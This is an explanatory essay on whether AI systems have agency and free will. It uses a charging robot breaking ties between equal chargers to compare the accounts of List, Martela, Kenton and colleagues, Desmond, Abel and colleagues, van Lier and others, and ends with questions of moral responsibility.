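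It is often enough for an agent to control whether one of the equal alternatives happens, without controlling which. List gives the example of voting "yes" in a committee by raising his arm. His intention to vote explains why he raised an arm, but if either arm would count, it may not explain why he raised the right arm rather than the left. Nobody would conclude from this that he had no control over his vote.

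When a robot's goals rank two chargers equally, control over whether it charges isn't enough if the difference between the chargers matters. Suppose a neighbour owns the left-hand charger and pays for its electricity, and the robot has no information about owners. Its goals control whether it charges, but not whether it uses the neighbour's electricity. To control that, it would need to represent who owns each charger and give ownership some weight, and then the two chargers might no longer tie.

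Most of the robot's decisions are not ties. If its scores always came out equal, however good or bad the chargers were, its goals would never control which one it took. We can therefore say that the robot generally controls which charger it takes, because it takes the better one when there is one, while denying that it controlled this particular left turn.

### A game-playing agent and a fictional drone

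*Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) applies conditions like List's to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the ability to carry out plans. Such an agent can set its own goals, break them into steps and change its tactics based on the results. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. He concludes that both seem to meet all three conditions, because understanding and predicting what they do requires us to assume they have free will. He thinks this applies broadly to current agents built on language models.

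Martela calls what these agents have "functional free will". List broadly agrees with him but would drop "functional", because it could suggest a lesser version of some "physical" free will. List thinks free will exists only at the level where we describe something as an agent.

The argument works well for decisions that an agent's goals explain. But if Voyager needs wood and stands between two identical trees, its goals explain why it cuts one down but not why it picks that one, and we can explain the pick without assuming free will. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* describes Martela's third condition more loosely, as requiring that an action come from the agent's "own states or intentions" rather than from chance or outside force. The robot's left turn would pass under this wording, because its stored list is one of its own states, though it fails under List's. The cart's turn would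 fail under both because a coin toss settles it.

### Agents that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The charger test relies on the same idea. A policy is the rule that connects what a system observes with what it does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

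Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can step left or right, but there is ice on the ground. With probability p it goes the way it meant to, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q and otherwise on the left. If p is 0.75 and q is 0.9, the mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time by stepping right and 30% by stepping left. In general, stepping right improves its chance by

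```
(2p − 1)(2q − 1)
```

which here is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If an experimenter changes q to 0.1, the advantage becomes −0.4. A mouse that has the chance to learn about this will start stepping left, and this change in its policy is evidence that it is an agent.

The formula gives zero, meaning a tie, if p or q is 0.5. When q is 0.5, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, much as the robot's chargers are equally good. When p is 0.5, the ice is so slippery that the mouse is equally likely to end up on either side whatever it tries to do. Its options are then equal only because its choice doesn't affect where it goes.

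Experiments like this can also reveal what an agent wants. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to how slippery the ice is. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

To prove that their method finds the right agents, Kenton and colleagues assume that each agent has a fixed order of preference among its policies and, when several are equally good, always follows whichever of them comes first. Otherwise the mouse might switch sides in a tie for no reason, and an experimenter who had just changed something else could mistake this for a response. The robot's list also prevents such switches. In this theory, a tie-break could confuse the experimenter if it varied, but it is not a sign of agency.

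#### Crossing the wires

The definition is harder for the robot to meet than the charger test suggests. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room. The thermostat won't adapt, so on its own it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as one.

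An engineer could similarly cross the robot's steering wires, so that the signal for "right" turns it left. With scores of 40 and 41, the robot would signal "right" and drive left. If it kept rechecking its scores, the left-hand charger, now closer, would soon score higher, and the robot would signal "left" and turn back to the right. It would go back and forth between the chargers until its battery ran out. The robot can adapt to a change in a charger because its program takes account of charging times, but it can't adapt to a change in its steering. By this stricter test, the agent is the robot together with an engineer who would have rewritten the program.

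Kenton and colleagues say much the same about machines that learn by trial and error. The training process can be an agent even if the frozen policy it produces isn't. Language models are a partial exception because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, people can teach them some things in a prompt. A language-model agent that read "your steering is reversed" might swap its commands without further training.

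### What the location of a tie reveals

We can learn a great deal about a machine's goals from the conditions under which its options are tied, but little from how it breaks the tie. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses such ties in an algorithm for working out what an agent knows about its world. The algorithm mixes two sets of conditions in varying proportions and estimates the proportion at which the agent's best decision changes. At that proportion, the agent has at least two equally good decisions.

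A technician who couldn't read the robot's program could do something similar by hand. If both chargers are 10 metres away and the left-hand one takes 50 minutes, the robot switches to the right-hand charger as soon as that one takes less than 50. If the technician moves the right-hand charger 5 metres further away, the robot doesn't switch until that charger takes less than 45 minutes. The technician can infer that the robot treats an extra metre as equal to an extra minute of charging. This method would work just as well if the robot broke ties to the right. It would fail with the cart and the ball, because no charging time would change what they do.

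### Agency as weighing goals

Desmond, in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, gives symmetry breaking a much larger role. Many biologists and philosophers define an agent as anything that can direct its behaviour toward goals. Desmond objects that natural selection can design an animal to pursue a goal, as an engineer designs a robot lawnmower, and that neither is then the cause of its own behaviour. On Desmond's account, an organism acts as an agent when its inherited goals conflict and natural selection hasn't already determined which takes priority. A gazelle that sees a lion approaching while it grazes can't both keep eating and run away. For a moment the two goals are balanced, and the gazelle breaks the symmetry by giving one of them priority.

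The robot has only one goal, and the chargers are equally good ways of achieving it, so its tie is not an example of weighing competing goals. Desmond also thinks that some information from the environment, such as the lion coming a little closer, always settles a real deliberation. Without such input, a "decision" is just noise or random choice, so this requirement excludes the cart too.

Giving the robot a second goal wouldn't make it deliberate. If its program also subtracted a point for each unit of battery wear, it would balance the two goals by a fixed formula. Desmond compares this to a judge who must reduce a sentence by 25% for three mitigating factors and by 30% for four. The judge is only calculating, because whoever wrote the rule has already done the deliberating.

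One objection is that a rock tipping off a ledge also breaks a symmetry. Desmond answers that Newton's laws had already determined how the rock would fall. That answer alone doesn't distinguish the rock from a gazelle, which is also subject to the laws of physics. But Desmond also treats agency as an explanation that competes with others, especially design by natural selection. Forces completely explain the rock's fall, whereas an inherited program may not explain why this gazelle ran when it did.

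The language-model agent is a harder case. Suppose it is instructed to charge fully and to return within the hour, but can't do both. No engineer wrote a formula for weighing one against the other, though training may have produced something equivalent. Desmond allows that natural selection can give an animal the capacity to deliberate without determining how each deliberation will end, and training might do the same for a language model. He thinks we have to judge such cases one at a time, since even a person acts as an agent in some respects and not in others.

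The definitions give different answers for the four machines:

| Definition | Ball | Cart with a coin | Robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional agency | no | no | yes | yes |
| Free will (List) | no | no | probably not | possibly |
| Adapts when a charger changes | no | no | yes | yes, if it compares the chargers |
| Adapts when its steering changes (the stricter test from Kenton and colleagues) | no | no | only together with its engineer | possibly, if someone tells it |
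| Weighs competing goals (Desmond) | no | no | no | unclear |

### Whether agency depends on how we look

The two tests based on the work of Kenton and colleagues give different results for the robot because they treat different things as part of its policy. When a charger improves, we can say that the robot has adapted because it goes right instead of left, or that it hasn't adapted because it is following the same rule with different numbers.

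In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether any system has agency depends on choices that the system itself doesn't settle. They start with a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to pursue them. They argue that checking any of these four properties requires first making such a choice. They call a full set of these choices a reference frame.

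Whether a robot breaks a tie itself depends partly on where we draw its boundary. If we include the whole robot, its tie-breaking list is inside and the robot broke the tie, but if we include only the part that compares scores, the list is an outside influence. The same problem arises when a language-model agent draws a word at random. Abel and colleagues mention that we can count the random number generator as part of a learning system or leave it out.

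Goals depend on a choice too. We could say that the ball's goal is to get lower, and that it adapts to the slope to do so. We could even say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that as its goal. To exclude such cases, we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Dennett suggests asking whether talk of goals is useful. It isn't useful for the ball, because we can already predict from the slope which way it will roll. For the robot, knowing that it prefers near, quick chargers lets us predict what it will do in a room we have never seen.

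Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, since it is zero relative to the driver and 50 kilometres an hour relative to someone on the pavement, but everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer. Some frames are much more useful than others. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose among them, and mention predictive power as one possible standard. That standard still distinguishes the robot from the ball, but the question of whether the robot "itself" broke the tie may have no single answer.

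### Objections to calling current systems agents

Some critics deny that language models have the beliefs and goals that List's first condition requires. A model may give different users inconsistent answers, which suggests that it is only producing likely text. List answers with an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann, who think a system trained to predict text may develop something like beliefs because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. Whether a given model has done so is then mostly a matter for experiment, and the charger test is a modest example. An agent that went to the quicker charger regardless of how the description was worded would show some stability.

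Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, similarly tested language models with moral dilemmas. Porter set the temperature to zero to remove random draws, then introduced new facts, such as a personal relationship or social pressure. The models changed their judgements in response to new information and to inconsistencies that came to light. Porter takes this as evidence for a limited form of compatibilist free will, which depends on responding to reasons rather than on being undetermined. The results support the claim that a deterministic system can respond to reasons, but they give much less support to Porter's idea that models feel discomfort when their answers conflict, because a model could revise an answer without feeling anything.

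#### Whether anything is up to the machine

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Maud van Lier proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to". This is narrower than accounts that count anything that changes its surroundings, including earthquakes, as an agent. On her view, an agent's behaviour follows stable patterns that depend on its kind, personal history and environment, but the agent can always depart from them. She calls this "indeterminate determinability", a term from the philosopher Edmund Husserl.

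Neither the robot nor the cart fits this description, because the robot never departs from its pattern in a tie and the cart has no pattern. Van Lier thinks language models can be argued either way. Their probabilities give them stable patterns and their random draws allow departures, but it is unclear whether training counts as a personal history, or whether a model can choose not to respond.

This is the only definition here for which ties might matter a great deal. Van Lier builds on the philosopher Helen Steward's view that an animal has to eat but can still settle when it eats, which route it takes and how it grasps its food. Settling many of these details means picking among equally good options. If settling them is what makes an animal an agent, a tie-break is part of its agency. But van Lier claims only that it makes sense to call something an agent if such details appear to be up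 to it, and doesn't claim to show that they really are. A robot with a good pseudo-random generator and a few habits could give the same appearance.

In 2023, van Lier also argued that language models were at most parts of "collaborative agents", because a person had to write the prompts and correct the results. The philosopher Sven Nyholm had made a similar point about robots under human supervision. List replies that a system may be an agent only while it is working on a task, just as a hibernating animal's agency is on hold for the winter. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. Martela's description of agents that set their own goals weakens the objection further, since a person may start such an agent without directing each step. For example, nobody tells the charging robot when to look for a charger.

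*A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) takes a more demanding view from biology, connecting agency with the way living things keep rebuilding the structures that sustain them. It distinguishes autonomy, which involves regenerating those structures, from agency, which involves anticipating events and adjusting one's interactions with the environment from within. The robot recharges its battery but can't regrow a worn wheel, so it lacks autonomy in this sense. It looks ahead a little when it compares charging times, though an engineer supplied the method. The theory doesn't exclude artificial systems altogether. It treats agency as a matter of degree to be investigated at particular time scales, so it doesn't quickly settle whether the robot or a language-model agent has it.

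### What follows for responsibility

List and Martela both think free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. List adds that a responsible agent must be capable of moral thinking. He doubts that non-human animals are, though they may have free will. Martela thinks AI agents are one step closer to being responsible for their actions, and that responsibility may move from developers to the agents. But Aalto University quotes him as saying that AI has no moral compass unless somebody programs one. He wants developers to know enough moral philosophy to teach their systems to make good decisions.

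Van Lier compares a cat that scratches a sofa with a twelve-year-old who writes on a wall. We can hold the child responsible because we expect the child to understand why this is wrong, but we don't expect that of the cat. If the robot uses the neighbour's electricity because the left-hand charger comes first in its list, it is in the cat's position. A language-model agent that had read whose charger it was could at least take this into account, but that doesn't settle whether it would understand why the neighbour might object.
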